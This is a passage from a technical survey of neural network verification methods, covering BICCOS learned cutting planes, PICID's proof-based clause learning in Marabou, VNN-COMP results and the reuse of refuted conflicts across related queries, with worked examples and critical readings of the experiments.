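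The published BICCOS algorithm does not perform unit propagation. Once neuron 1 is inactive, the cut r₁ + r₃ ≥ 1 implies that neuron 3 is active. A SAT solver would immediately fix neuron 3 as active, and the verifier could then recompute the bounds of later neurons. BICCOS instead relies on the bound computation to use the cut.

### Cuts in bound propagation

Ordinary bound propagation cannot use such a cut. It bounds each ReLU separately with two lines and leaves out the indicators, while a cut may connect neurons in different layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed this limitation with GCP-CROWN, which they introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. They had noticed that general mixed-integer solvers could solve some queries quickly, sometimes without any branching, even though the best network verifiers ran out of time on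 them. They attributed this to the solvers' cuts.

GCP-CROWN gives every cut an adjustable multiplier λ ≥ 0. Take the cut r(a) + r(b) ≤ 1 again. At every point that satisfies it, the expression λ(1 − r(a) − r(b)) is at least 0. Adding this expression to y can therefore only raise the value, and any upper bound on

y + λ(1 − r(a) − r(b))

is also an upper bound on y. The verifier can now bound this expression and forget the cut as a separate constraint.

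During back-substitution, the verifier now has to replace A − λr(a) where it used to replace A alone. The encoding provides two upper limits for A, namely 2r(a) and a + 2 − 2r(a). If the verifier mixes them in the right proportion, the indicator cancels and leaves

A − λr(a) ≤ (2 − λ)/4 · (a + 2).

With λ = 0 this is the upper line of the triangle, and a larger λ makes the line flatter. The same happens for *b*. Continuing the substitution to the input gives y ≤ 3.1 − 0.5λ for any λ between 0 and 2. At λ = 2 the bound is 2.1, which linear programming would also give, and any λ above 1.8 in this range proves the query UNSAT.

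The verifier finds the multiplier λ and the slopes of the lower lines together by gradient ascent on a graphics processor. A badly chosen multiplier makes the bound looser but never wrong. The paper's general rule covers any linear inequality over the inputs, outputs and indicators of unstable neurons in any layers.

Zhang and colleagues took their cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which ran on the CPU with branching switched off while bound propagation explored branches on the GPU. This combination was the first to verify every query in the oval20 benchmark, averaging under five seconds per query. But it fails on large networks. When Zhou and colleagues tried the solver CPLEX on networks with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters, it could not solve even the first relaxation within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts. BICCOS avoids this bottleneck by taking its cuts from subproblems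 that the search refutes anyway.

This creates a new difficulty because the cuts involve the same neurons that the search splits. Splitting a neuron makes its indicator a constant, which the propagation rule from 2022 does not allow for. Zhou and colleagues extend the rule so that all subproblems can share one list of cuts. Otherwise, the verifier would have to rewrite the cuts for each subproblem's splits, and there may be thousands of subproblems. For a split neuron, the extended rule replaces the indicator with 0 or 1 and, like Beta-CROWN, adds a multiplier for the phase constraint. Without cuts, the rule reduces to Beta-CROWN.

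### Strengthening the cuts

Since the other branches of a search tree already satisfy a naive clause, BICCOS has to shorten its cuts to get any benefit from them in the same tree. It uses the multipliers of the phase constraints as a first clue to which phases it can drop:

1. Give each phase on the refuted trail an *influence score*, which is the improvement in the bound when the search made that split.
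2. Keep every phase with a positive multiplier, since it contributed to the current bound.
3. Among the phases with multiplier zero, drop those with the lowest scores.
4. Compute the bound again with only the remaining phases and the cuts found so far. If it still proves UNSAT, the remaining phases give a shorter cut.
5. Repeat with the shorter list until the bound no longer proves UNSAT.

Leaf 3 of the three-neuron example has the trail "*c* active, *a* active, *b* active". The first two splits left the bound at 3.1 and the third lowered it to 2.1, so *c* and *a* both have a score of zero and would both be dispensable by score alone. But any proof of 2.1 must use the phase of *a*, so *a* has a positive multiplier, whereas the multiplier of *c* can be zero. BICCOS can then drop *c*, confirm the bound of 2.1 and obtain the cut r(a) + r(b) ≤ 1. The naive cut r(a) + r(b) + r(c) ≤ 2 lowers the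 root bound only from 3.1 to 3.05.

Step 2 can also keep phases that are unnecessary for the refutation. The proof of the tightest bound on leaf 1 uses both phases, so if gradient ascent reaches that bound, BICCOS keeps both and learns only the naive cut.

Zhou and colleagues tested a much weaker version of the procedure than the algorithm allows. They ran a single round of strengthening and set the share of phases to drop at 50%, so every cut kept at least half of its trail. For a trail of thirty phases with a core of three, the cut would still have had at least fifteen literals, while Planet's filter might have found the three. But one round requires only one extra bound computation per trail, and a graphics processor can handle many trails at once.

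BICCOS also merges pairs of cuts, which is the same operation as resolution in a SAT solver. In the paper's example, r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1 and r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0 become r₁ ≤ 0. Written as clauses, the two cuts are ¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂ and ¬r₁ ∨ r₂, and resolving them on r₂ gives ¬r₁.

In a relaxation, though, the merged cut adds a new constraint. Adding the two inequalities gives 2r₁ ≤ 1, or r₁ ≤ 0.5, which becomes r₁ ≤ 0 only because r₁ must be an integer. The point r₁ = r₂ = 0.5 satisfies both original cuts but not the merged one. The merged cut is stronger because the two clauses share the literal ¬r₁. If two clauses share no literal, their resolvent is the sum of the two cuts, which the relaxation already implies.

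### Shallow branches and several trees

Without learning, the order in which a verifier visits subproblems does not affect how many it must refute, and depth-first search is slightly better because it uses memory more efficiently. BICCOS instead uses breadth-first search, which visits subproblems near the root first. Trails there are short, so refutations give cuts with few literals even before strengthening. This partly makes up for BICCOS doing only one round of strengthening.

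Zhou and colleagues also propose *multi-tree search*, a short phase before the main search. The verifier grows several search trees for the same query, each with different splits, and shares all cuts among them. A cut from one tree may refute a subproblem in another, which yields a further cut. In the experiments, the verifier ran five rounds, each time splitting the 50 subproblems whose bounds were closest to proving the property into 400 new ones. It then keeps the tree that it has expanded most often, discards the others and continues with all the cuts.

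Multi-tree search has the same purpose as NeuralSAT's restarts, which is to find constraints in one tree that can help in another. But NeuralSAT abandons its current tree when it restarts, while BICCOS tries alternative trees early, before it has done much work on any of them.

### The experiments

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with Beta-CROWN, which has no cuts, and with GCP-CROWN, which used cuts from a mixed-integer solver. They ran all three on the same machine with the same rule for choosing splits, so the comparison gives better evidence about the effect of learning than the earlier comparisons between unrelated programs.

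The table gives the number of queries verified, except for the three networks whose names begin with "CNN", where it gives the percentage of images verified. These three classify small CIFAR images, and the property is robustness to pixel changes of up to 2/255. "Automatic" is the default version of BICCOS, which turns multi-tree search and solver-made cuts on or off for each problem. The upper bound excludes only queries with known counterexamples.

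| Benchmark | Beta-CROWN | Solver-made cuts | Learned cuts | Learned cuts, multi-tree | Automatic | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (30 queries) | 20 | 25 | 22 | 21 | 26 | 29 |
| cifar100-2024 (200) | 119 | 119 | 125 | 123 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 (200) | 135 | 134 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 157 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
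| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 57.5% |

(For oval22, the paper gives the upper bound as 29 in one place and as 90%, or 27 queries, in another.)

The best evidence for learned cuts is the comparison between the "Beta-CROWN" and "Learned cuts" columns. Learned cuts did better on all ten benchmarks in the paper's ablation study, by 1.5 to 6.7 percentage points. The solver produced no cuts on cifar100-2024 and tinyimagenet-2024 because the networks were too large for it, but learned cuts still verified six more queries than Beta-CROWN on the first and five more on the second.

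The headline results for oval22 (26 queries) and CNN-B-Adv (54.5%) depend less on learned cuts. Both come from the automatic version. On oval22, learned cuts alone verified 22 queries, fewer than the 25 that GCP-CROWN verified with solver-made cuts. The average number of cuts per hard query was 148 with learned cuts alone, 5,635 with the solver's cuts and 5,718 in the automatic version, so nearly all the cuts behind the best oval22 result must have come from the solver.

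The paper also claims that multi-tree search "significantly boosts performance" and cites the rise to 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv. But the version that adds only multi-tree search reached 52.5% on that benchmark, half a point higher than the version without it. Across the ten benchmarks, multi-tree search improved the result on two, didn't change it on four and worsened it on four. The largest loss was 3.3 points on oval22, or one query out of thirty. These differences are small enough to be chance, and they don't support the claim. Multi-tree search also takes two to ten seconds per query.

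No tested version of BICCOS uses naive cuts without strengthening, and none uses the learned constraints only as clauses. The experiments therefore show that the method as a whole helps, but not how much of the gain comes from excluding fractional values, which is Zhou and colleagues' main reason for preferring cuts to clauses. The base version also searches breadth-first, but this should not matter much by itself.

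### Cuts and subproblems

BICCOS needs few cuts. The version with learned cuts alone averaged between 91 and 169 per hard query, partly because it strengthened trails only during the first 40 rounds of branch and bound. The table shows how many subproblems the verifiers visited on the queries that required branching.

| Benchmark | Subproblems, Beta-CROWN | Subproblems, learned cuts | Learned cuts per query |
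|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv (CIFAR) | 63,810 | 18,614 | 169 |
| oval22 | 36,299 | 10,589 | 148 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 9,804 | 163 |
| cifar100-2024 | 1,886 | 1,465 | 129 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 907 | 903 | 135 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 26,609 | 154 |

On the first three benchmarks, the search with cuts visited about a quarter to a half as many subproblems as the search without them. One would expect this reduction if a few short cutting planes apply in many parts of the tree.

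On CNN-A-Mix-4, BICCOS instead needs seventeen times as many subproblems as Beta-CROWN. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts may help less on some complex problems. A simpler explanation is that BICCOS verified more of the images, 55% compared with 51% for Beta-CROWN. If each method's average covers only the queries that method solved, a few very hard extra queries could account for the increase. The same effect would make the reductions in the other rows look smaller than they are.

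On tinyimagenet-2024, the average time per verified query fell from 28.9 to 13.9 seconds, but the number of subproblems hardly changed, so pruning probably doesn't explain the drop. The two averages may also cover different queries.

Strengthening adds 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard queries, which is up to a fifth of the 100-second limit per query on cifar100-2024. With a much shorter limit, the cuts might not save enough time to make up for this. Zhou and colleagues note that BICCOS relies on the two linear pieces of the ReLU, so it would need to be extended to handle other activation functions, and that the benefit of the cuts varies with the network.

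### Related constraints: Venus and Clip-and-Verify

The verifier Venus, which Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues published in 2020, already used constraints on phase indicators. These constraints express implications between neurons, which Venus finds by analysing how neurons depend on each other. In the one-input network, for example, the second neuron can be active only if the first one is, which as an inequality is r₂ ≤ r₁. According to Zhou and colleagues, Venus does not derive its constraints from refuted subproblems and has no way to strengthen them.

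Venus uses a mixed-integer solver, so Zhou and colleagues gave the BICCOS cuts to one too, to compare the cuts themselves. The solver was faster with these cuts than Venus's successor, Venus2, on all four benchmarks they tried, even though Venus2 also splits the query into several stronger mixed-integer problems. This suggests that the cuts are strong. However, BICCOS found them by running its own search first, and it isn't clear from the paper whether the solver's times include that search, so they shouldn't be read as the time a verifier built this way would take.

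α,β-CROWN has since gained another way to use linear constraints. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-and-Verify*, use constraints that the verifier already has to remove parts of the input region and to tighten the bounds of neurons inside the network. In some cases this reduced the number of subproblems by 96%.

The three-neuron network shows the idea. At the root, bound propagation gives

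y ≤ x₁ + 0.05x₂ + 2.05.

An undesired output requires y ≥ 2.2, so every counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.1. The verifier can discard the part with x₁ < 0.1, which is more than half of the input region. On the remaining region, *a* and *b* are at least −0.9 instead of −2, so their triangles are thinner and the root bound falls from 3.1 to about 2.72. Three more rounds of the same calculation lower it to 2.11 and prove the query UNSAT without any splits or refuted trails.

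BICCOS can learn only from subproblems it has refuted, whereas clipping can use the bound of a subproblem that is still open. But clipping learns about regions of the input rather than combinations of phases. Like NeuralSAT's input tightening, it probably works best when the network has few inputs. The strength of a cut on two phase indicators doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

### Standings in the verification competition

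The annual competition VNN-COMP runs all entrants on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2024, when it already included BICCOS, and in both competitions since. The table gives three verifiers' regular-track results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

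| Verifier | 2025 (7 ranked) | 2026 (13 ranked) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1st, 1,566.9 points | 1st, 2,344.0 points |
| NeuralSAT | 2nd, 1,430.2 points | 4th, 1,725.5 points |
| Marabou | did not compete | did not compete |

(The best verifier on each benchmark gets 100 points, and there were more benchmarks in 2026, so the scores are not comparable between years.)

Marabou did take part in 2024. Zhou and colleagues report that it verified none of the queries in cifar100-2024 and tinyimagenet-2024, using figures from *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024).

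NeuralSAT's drop to fourth place is weak evidence about clause learning. The two reports list the same version of its code, so the changes were mainly in the benchmarks, the rules and the competitors. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 5 the year before. A wrong answer loses as many points as fifteen correct ones earn. NeuralSAT still proved more UNSAT queries than PyRAT, which finished third.

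The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It scored 2,278.6 points, 65.4 fewer than α,β-CROWN. Its description lists bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and a fast branch and bound on graphics processors, but does not mention learning from refuted subproblems. α,β-CROWN combines BICCOS with solver-made cuts and many other techniques, so the ranking does not show how much each one contributed.

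Many of the competition's queries could not have benefited from learning, because they can be solved without branching. SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant that runs only an adversarial attack and then bound propagation, solved 1,551 queries in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

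## PICID, which reads clauses off proofs of infeasibility

Planet, DeepCDCL and BICCOS all do extra computation to find out which phases a refutation depends on. PICID gets this information from a proof that the verifier has already produced. The proof lists the multipliers that produce the contradiction. PICID uses them to identify the bounds involved, then traces those bounds back to decisions. This takes more bookkeeping during the search but avoids repeating any refutation.

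PICID grew out of work on checking whether UNSAT answers are correct. In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to write a proof for every UNSAT answer, and they suggested that the multipliers could also be used to derive short conflict clauses. In March 2025, Isac and colleagues published a method for deriving such clauses. The second version of that paper presents PICID, a tool that learns clauses and proves its answers.

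### What a Marabou proof contains

A Marabou proof is a tree with the same shape as the search tree. Each inner node records a split, and its two children take opposite phases of the same neuron. Each leaf holds a vector of multipliers that combines the linear equations into a contradiction. A node may also hold *lemmas*, which are bounds that Marabou derived using the ReLU function. These bounds are valid at that node and everywhere below it.

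The 2022 paper's example has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The two neurons have inputs z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = −2h₁, and the output is y = h₂. The undesired outputs lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Marabou splits the first neuron and then, in the active case, the second.

| Leaf | Contradiction | Phases it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 inactive | −x₁ + x₂ + z₁ should be 0 but is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 inactive |
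| 1 active, 2 inactive | h₂ is at most 0, but h₂ = y is at least 0.25 | 2 inactive |
| 1 active, 2 active | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂ should be 0 but is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 | 1 active, 2 active |

A separate checker walks through the tree and confirms that the root matches the query, that every split covers both phases, that each lemma follows one of a fixed list of rules, and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction. In the 2022 experiments, checking usually took considerably less time than solving the query.

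The proofs can be very large, though. One counterexample proves a SAT answer, but the proof tree for an UNSAT answer grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. A method that always produced short proofs of UNSAT would prove that NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory, and may well be impossible.

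### From a proof to a clause

At the second leaf in the table, the trail has two phases but the contradiction uses only one, so the verifier can learn r₂ ("neuron 2 active") instead of the naive clause ¬r₁ ∨ r₂. The other two leaves give r₁ and ¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂. The three clauses contradict each other, so the query is UNSAT.

This is easy to see because every bound in the example comes directly from the query or from a decision. In a real search, many bounds come from lemmas, which may themselves depend on decisions. PICID therefore analyses a refuted leaf in several steps:

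1. Add up the equations using the leaf's multipliers. This gives one equation of the form d₁v₁ + … + dₙvₙ = 0.
2. For each variable with a positive coefficient, look up where its upper bound came from. For each variable with a negative coefficient, do the same with its lower bound.
3. If the bound was part of the query, ignore it. If it came from a decision, put that phase on a list. If it came from a lemma, set the lemma aside for the next step.
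4. Drop lemmas that the contradiction can do without, until only a minimal set is left.
5. Treat each remaining lemma like the leaf, starting from the multipliers that prove it, but use only bounds that are older than the lemma.
6. When no lemmas are left to trace, take the opposite of every phase on the list. These literals form the clause.

The age limit in step 5 prevents circular reasoning. A neuron's output bound may have led to a tighter input bound, which later led to an even tighter output bound. If the analysis always looked up the newest bound, it could trace the input bound back to the output bound that was derived from it, so Marabou numbers the lemmas in the order it derived them.

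(An active phase can also enter the proof through the equation h = z instead of a bound. At the third leaf in the table, the multiplier of h₁ = z₁ is −2, so the analysis counts "neuron 1 active" as used.)

The clause-learning paper demonstrates the analysis on a slightly larger toy network. Both inputs are between 1 and 2, and the network computes

- z₁ = x₁ − x₂
- z₂ = −2h₁
- z₃ = h₁
- y = h₂ + 2h₃

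The undesired outputs are y ≤ −1, and z₃ is at most 1 before any split. Suppose the trail is "2 inactive, 3 inactive". The solver returns the multiplier −1 for the equation h₁ − z₃ = 0 and −2 for h₂ + 2h₃ − y = 0. The result is

−h₁ + z₃ − 2h₂ − 4h₃ + 2y = 0.

| Bound used | Contribution to the sum | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ and h₃ ≥ 0 | 0 | query, since no ReLU output is negative |
| z₃ ≤ 0 | 0 | decision "3 inactive" |
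| y ≤ −1 | −2 | query, from the undesired outputs |

The left-hand side is at most −2, so it cannot be 0. Making neuron 2 inactive changed only the upper bounds of z₂ and h₂, and the sum uses neither bound. The only decision on the list is "3 inactive", so the learned clause is r₃.

Now suppose that Marabou had not decided the phase of neuron 3 but derived it. The last equation gives h₃ = (y − h₂)/2 ≤ −0.5, and a neuron whose output cannot be positive must be inactive, so Marabou records the lemma z₃ ≤ 0. The analysis finds this lemma behind the bound on z₃ and moves on to the lemma's own multipliers. They use only y ≤ −1 and h₂ ≥ 0, both from the query. No decision ends up on the list, so the clause is empty, which means that the whole query is UNSAT. (It obviously is, because y can never be negative. A real verifier would have noticed this before splitting anything.)

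The first version of the method treats a lemma differently if it fixes a neuron's phase. Marabou passes that phase to the SAT solver as a forced literal, which may appear in a learned clause just as a decision may. Marabou computes which earlier phases forced the literal only if the SAT solver requests them, which avoids this computation for the many forced phases that play no part in a conflict.

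### Proofs that contain too many lemmas

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) makes proofs smaller by dropping unnecessary lemmas. Marabou stores every lemma when it derives it, long before it is clear whether any contradiction will depend on it. The analysis follows dependencies back from the leaves to find the lemmas that no leaf depends on. The paper also proposes this analysis as a basis for clause learning.

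A second step uses the margin by which each contradiction succeeds. In the toy network, the sum is at most −2 but only has to be below 0. Without the lemma z₃ ≤ 0, the old bound z₃ ≤ 1 applies again and the sum rises to −1, which is still a contradiction. The lemma is therefore unnecessary even though the proof uses it. In general, the algorithm computes how much each lemma lowers the sum, sorts the lemmas by this amount and drops them from the smallest upwards for as long as the margin lasts. For a given vector of multipliers, this leaves the smallest possible number of lemmas. (The pseudocode also lets the algorithm use up the margin exactly, which at a leaf would leave a sum of 0 and no contradiction.)

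A "global" variant first tries to drop the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, because dropping one of these may make a chain of others unnecessary. The next table gives the average proof size in multiplier vectors.

| Benchmark | Original proof | After tracing dependencies | Also minimised (global variant) | Change in checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 53,145 | −88% |
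| Cersyve | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,493 | −80% |
| CORA (digits) | 49,202 | 15,200 | 11,550 | −78% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,847 | −29% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,027 | −66% |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,063 | −84% |

Verification took 7% to 20% longer with the global variant on five of the benchmarks and was marginally faster on MaxLeaky.

Most of the reduction comes from tracing alone, which removed more than half of the proof on every benchmark except MaxLeaky. If most lemmas are irrelevant to every refutation, basing learned clauses on the decisions behind all the lemmas would make the clauses much longer than necessary.

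Smaller proofs also saved memory. With a limit of 16 GB, the original version of Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 UNSAT. With tracing, it never ran out and proved 107 UNSAT. Adding minimisation lowered this number to 104, or 96 with the global variant. On CORA, the simpler form of minimisation raised the number of UNSAT queries slightly, from 118 with tracing alone to 122.

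### Cheap clauses, but not minimal ones

PICID's main advantage over elastic filtering is that it needs less computation. Planet's filter solves a linear program for every literal in the clause and one more at the end. PICID computes one weighted sum of equations for the leaf and one for each lemma it traces, without solving any linear programs. The verifier has to maintain the multipliers throughout the search, but it would do that anyway if the user wants a proof.

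However, the clauses are not guaranteed to be minimal. In the toy network, when z₃ ≤ 0 came from a decision, the analysis learned r₃, although the contradiction would have held without that bound. PICID drops unnecessary lemmas but never unnecessary decisions, so "3 inactive" stays on the list.

The choice of which lemmas to drop can also make a clause longer than necessary. Suppose a contradiction has a margin of 1 and uses three lemmas. Lemma A lowers the sum by 0.9 and depends on ten decisions. Lemmas B and C lower it by 0.4 each and depend on none. The algorithm starts with the smallest amounts, so it drops B and C and keeps A. This leaves the fewest lemmas but produces a clause with ten literals, whereas dropping only A would have produced a clause with no literals. The global variant might avoid this, but it counts the lemmas that A depends on, not the decisions.

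Finally, the analysis considers only the multipliers that the solver happened to return, and a different set might have used fewer phases.

In the first version of their paper, Isac and colleagues tried to shorten the finished clauses. Their procedure removes half of the literals at a time, starting with the latest decisions, and checks whether the old multipliers still give a contradiction. If so, the shorter clause is valid. Otherwise the procedure puts literals back, even though a new proof might have been possible without them. Removing late decisions first should leave clauses that apply near the root of the tree. Each check only computes a sum, yet the average time on ACAS Xu rose from 2,550 to 2,769 seconds. Isac and colleagues don't report clause lengths, so it's unclear whether the procedure removed too few literals or the shorter clauses saved less time than it took to find them.

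### How Marabou works with a SAT solver

NeuralSAT and BICCOS run their own search, whereas PICID uses an existing SAT solver, CaDiCaL, for the Boolean part and Marabou as the theory solver. The two communicate through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface that lets an outside program take part in a SAT solver's search. According to Isac and colleagues, no theory solver for neural networks had used IPASIR-UP before.

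CaDiCaL tells Marabou when it assigns a phase, starts a new decision level or backtracks. Marabou updates its bounds accordingly, and after a backtrack it restores the bounds it had at the earlier level. CaDiCaL also sends Marabou several kinds of request:

- Which other phases follow from the current ones?
- Why did a phase that Marabou reported earlier follow? Marabou answers with a clause, which it derives from the proof of that phase.
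- Is there a conflict? If so, Marabou supplies the conflict clause one literal at a time.
- Which neuron should the search split next?
- If every neuron has a phase, does a real counterexample exist?

CaDiCaL does everything else, including unit propagation, conflict analysis on the learned clauses, backjumping and restarts. If Marabou finds a real counterexample before all neurons have a phase, the search can stop at once.

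PICID chooses the next split by combining Marabou's own rule with VSIDS, a popular rule from SAT solving. VSIDS gives each variable a score, raises it whenever the variable appears in a new conflict clause, and regularly lowers all scores so that recent conflicts count most. The search is therefore steered toward neurons involved in recent contradictions.

Clause learning also requires a different kind of proof, because after backjumps and restarts the search no longer forms a single tree like the one in Marabou's 2022 proofs. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a format used by SMT solvers (general solvers that combine Boolean logic with theories such as arithmetic). An Alethe proof is a list of steps, each of which applies a named rule to earlier steps, so it can contain both arithmetic and reasoning about clauses. An independent program, Carcara, checks the proof.

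### What the clauses contributed

The first version of the paper has the most informative experiment on the clauses themselves, run on small robot navigation networks with 32 ReLUs. UNSAT queries took an average of 2.34 seconds with clauses from proofs, 3.18 with naive clauses, and 3.09 with minimal cores from Gurobi. All three methods used the same restarts and split rule, so better clauses probably explain most of the 26% saving over naive clauses. The comparison with Gurobi is harder to interpret, because that method also used Gurobi in place of Marabou's own linear programming solver.

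On the 2,126 SAT queries, Marabou without learning was fastest, averaging 0.054 seconds compared with 0.066 seconds with clauses learned from proofs. Both times are so short that the difference hardly matters.

The second experiment used the 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 30 hours each. The averages below cover only the queries that every version solved.

| Version | UNSAT, average (s) | All queries, average (s) |
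|---|---|---|
| Marabou without clause learning | 8,432 | 6,551 |
| Clauses from proofs | 3,246 | 2,550 |
| Clauses and VSIDS | 3,222 | 2,524 |
| Clauses and restarts | 2,927 | 2,308 |
| Clauses, VSIDS and restarts | 2,806 | 2,204 |

All versions with learning solved every query, while Marabou without learning solved 175. The best version was three times as fast as Marabou without learning, which fits the overall claim of a two- to threefold gain "over a similar approach".

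The second row is the most interesting because the average time fell by 61% without restarts and with Marabou's usual split rule, whereas naive clauses have almost no effect until the search restarts. The learned clauses therefore seem to prune the tree in which they arose, as expected of short clauses. Handing the search over to a SAT solver may also have helped, but the experiment did not include a version with naive clauses, which could have shown how much this helped.

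Isac and colleagues ran both sides of the comparison without parallel search and *symbolic bound tightening*, a form of bound propagation, because Marabou cannot yet write proofs for them. The comparison is therefore a fair test of clause learning. But the baseline was weaker than Marabou with these features on, and a user who switches to clause learning would lose them.

### Queries about activation patterns

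Because phases are already Boolean variables, a query can include them directly. A *neural activation pattern* is a set of neurons together with a required phase for each. For example, a user might check whether every input that matches a pattern typical of the digit 0 is labeled 0. A verifier can handle a single pattern by fixing the phases. It is harder to require that an input not match some other pattern, because then at least one of many neurons must have the opposite phase. A SAT solver can handle this requirement by adding one clause.

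Isac and colleagues compared their method with NeuralSAT and the fully optimised version of Marabou on four sets of such queries, with a time limit of two hours. The table gives the number of queries solved.

| Condition on the input | Queries | Clauses from proofs | Optimised Marabou | NeuralSAT | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches one pattern | 235 | 37 | 47 | 188 | SAT |
| Matches one, avoids one | 912 | 396 | 239 | 506 | SAT |
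| Matches one, avoids two | 1,020 | 612 | 408 | 156 | SAT |
| The same with a smaller input region | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,018 | UNSAT |

Clause learning does better relative to optimised Marabou as the logical structure of the queries becomes more complex. This supports the idea that a SAT solver should help most when the query has Boolean structure.

The comparison with NeuralSAT is harder to interpret. All its SAT answers came from the adversarial attack it runs before the search. When Isac and colleagues disabled the attack, NeuralSAT solved none of these queries. But every query ran on a single CPU, whereas NeuralSAT's successor gets much of its speed from computing thousands of bounds in parallel. NeuralSAT also needed a modified network that exposed the hidden neurons as outputs, because it has no other way to express the patterns.

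Only the last row tests proofs of UNSAT, and there optimised Marabou was by far the fastest, averaging 10 seconds per query compared with 430 for clause learning and 766 for NeuralSAT. Isac and colleagues suggest that the smaller input region made symbolic bound tightening especially effective, and on these queries tighter bounds helped far more than learned clauses. The abstract's claim that the method outperforms even highly optimised verifiers in some cases is therefore based on finding counterexamples.

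### PICID against Marabou

The second version of the paper compares PICID with Marabou on larger sets of queries. The table gives PICID's results on a single processor core.

| Benchmark | Answer | Marabou | PICID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | UNSAT | 84 | 98 |
| SafeNLP | UNSAT | 204 | 249 |
| MNIST | UNSAT | 166 | 212 |
| MNIST | SAT | 37 | 30 |

PICID proved 105 more UNSAT queries across the three benchmarks, an increase of 23%. MNIST had the largest gain but also the largest loss on SAT queries, with PICID finding seven fewer counterexamples. DeepCDCL showed the same pattern on its MNIST queries. This may be because clauses steer the search away from regions without counterexamples but don't indicate where a counterexample might be, and deriving them takes the same time whether or not one exists.

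Marabou is a natural baseline because PICID is built on it. Comparing the two shows what clause learning adds to Marabou, but not that PICID is competitive with other verifiers. Isac and colleagues expect NeuralSAT to be faster, though they note that its proofs are less detailed.

The value of this detail depends on the user. PICID's proofs contain the arithmetic, whereas NeuralSAT's checker relies on Gurobi for it. But detailed proofs are not necessarily quicker to check, as Duong and colleagues found when they compared their checker with Marabou's older one.

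PICID's method is now part of Marabou, and others have started to build on it. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds *probing*, a SAT-solving technique in which the solver tries a value for a variable and records what follows. With probing, Marabou solved 35 more UNSAT queries on MNIST than with PICID alone. The overhead of probing there was 19.2%, mostly because of a few extreme cases. The result suggests that learning from conflicts alone misses some useful links between neurons.

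### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Verifiers usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so a bound that should be exactly 0 may come out slightly above or below it. If such an error makes a possible case look impossible, the verifier may report UNSAT even though a counterexample exists. This is called *numerical unsoundness*.

In the 2022 experiments with Marabou, rounding errors invalidated the proofs of some leaves in 16 of the 113 UNSAT queries, but the answers were still correct. Most of the 16 queries had only a few faulty leaves, but one had many, possibly because its equations contained very small coefficients. The SMT solver cvc5 refuted each faulty leaf in less than 20 seconds. Isac and colleagues proposed this as a general repair, in which a fast verifier handles most leaves and a slower, exact solver handles only those whose proofs fail.

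PICID wrongly reported UNSAT on one SAT query from Cersyve, a benchmark of networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems. Because the query has a counterexample, any proof of UNSAT must contain a faulty step. Here the proof pointed to numerical unsoundness, which the UNSAT result alone would not have revealed.

Such failures were rare. By the counts in PICID's results table, 510 of the 514 proofs from the single-core version were valid, which is 99.2%. (The text of the paper gives 99.9%.)

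Isac and colleagues mention a limit of valid proofs in their work on proof minimisation. Verifiers, and therefore their proofs, treat the network as an ideal mathematical function, but the program that runs the network rounds its results. If an output lies very close to the edge of the undesired region, rounding may push it across even though the proof is correct.

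## Reusing learned conflicts across related queries

People often run a verifier many times on the same network. For example, to find how much an image's pixels can change without changing the network's classification, they repeat the query with different sizes of change. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. In March 2026, Elsaleh, Davis, Wu and Katz published a method that reuses refuted trails from one query in later ones. They added it to Marabou, but it would work with any branch-and-bound verifier.

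### Which conflicts remain valid

A *conflict* is a combination of phases that the verifier has refuted. A query q₂ *refines* a query q₁ if both concern the same network, q₁'s input region contains q₂'s, and every undesired output of q₂ is also undesired in q₁. For example, shrinking the input region or raising the threshold for undesired outputs from 2.2 to 2.5 refines a query.

Every conflict of q₁ is also a conflict of q₂. Suppose an input were a counterexample to q₂ and had all the phases in the conflict. It would also lie in q₁'s region, produce an output that is undesired in q₁, and give every neuron the same phase, so it would be a counterexample to q₁ that the verifier has already ruled out.

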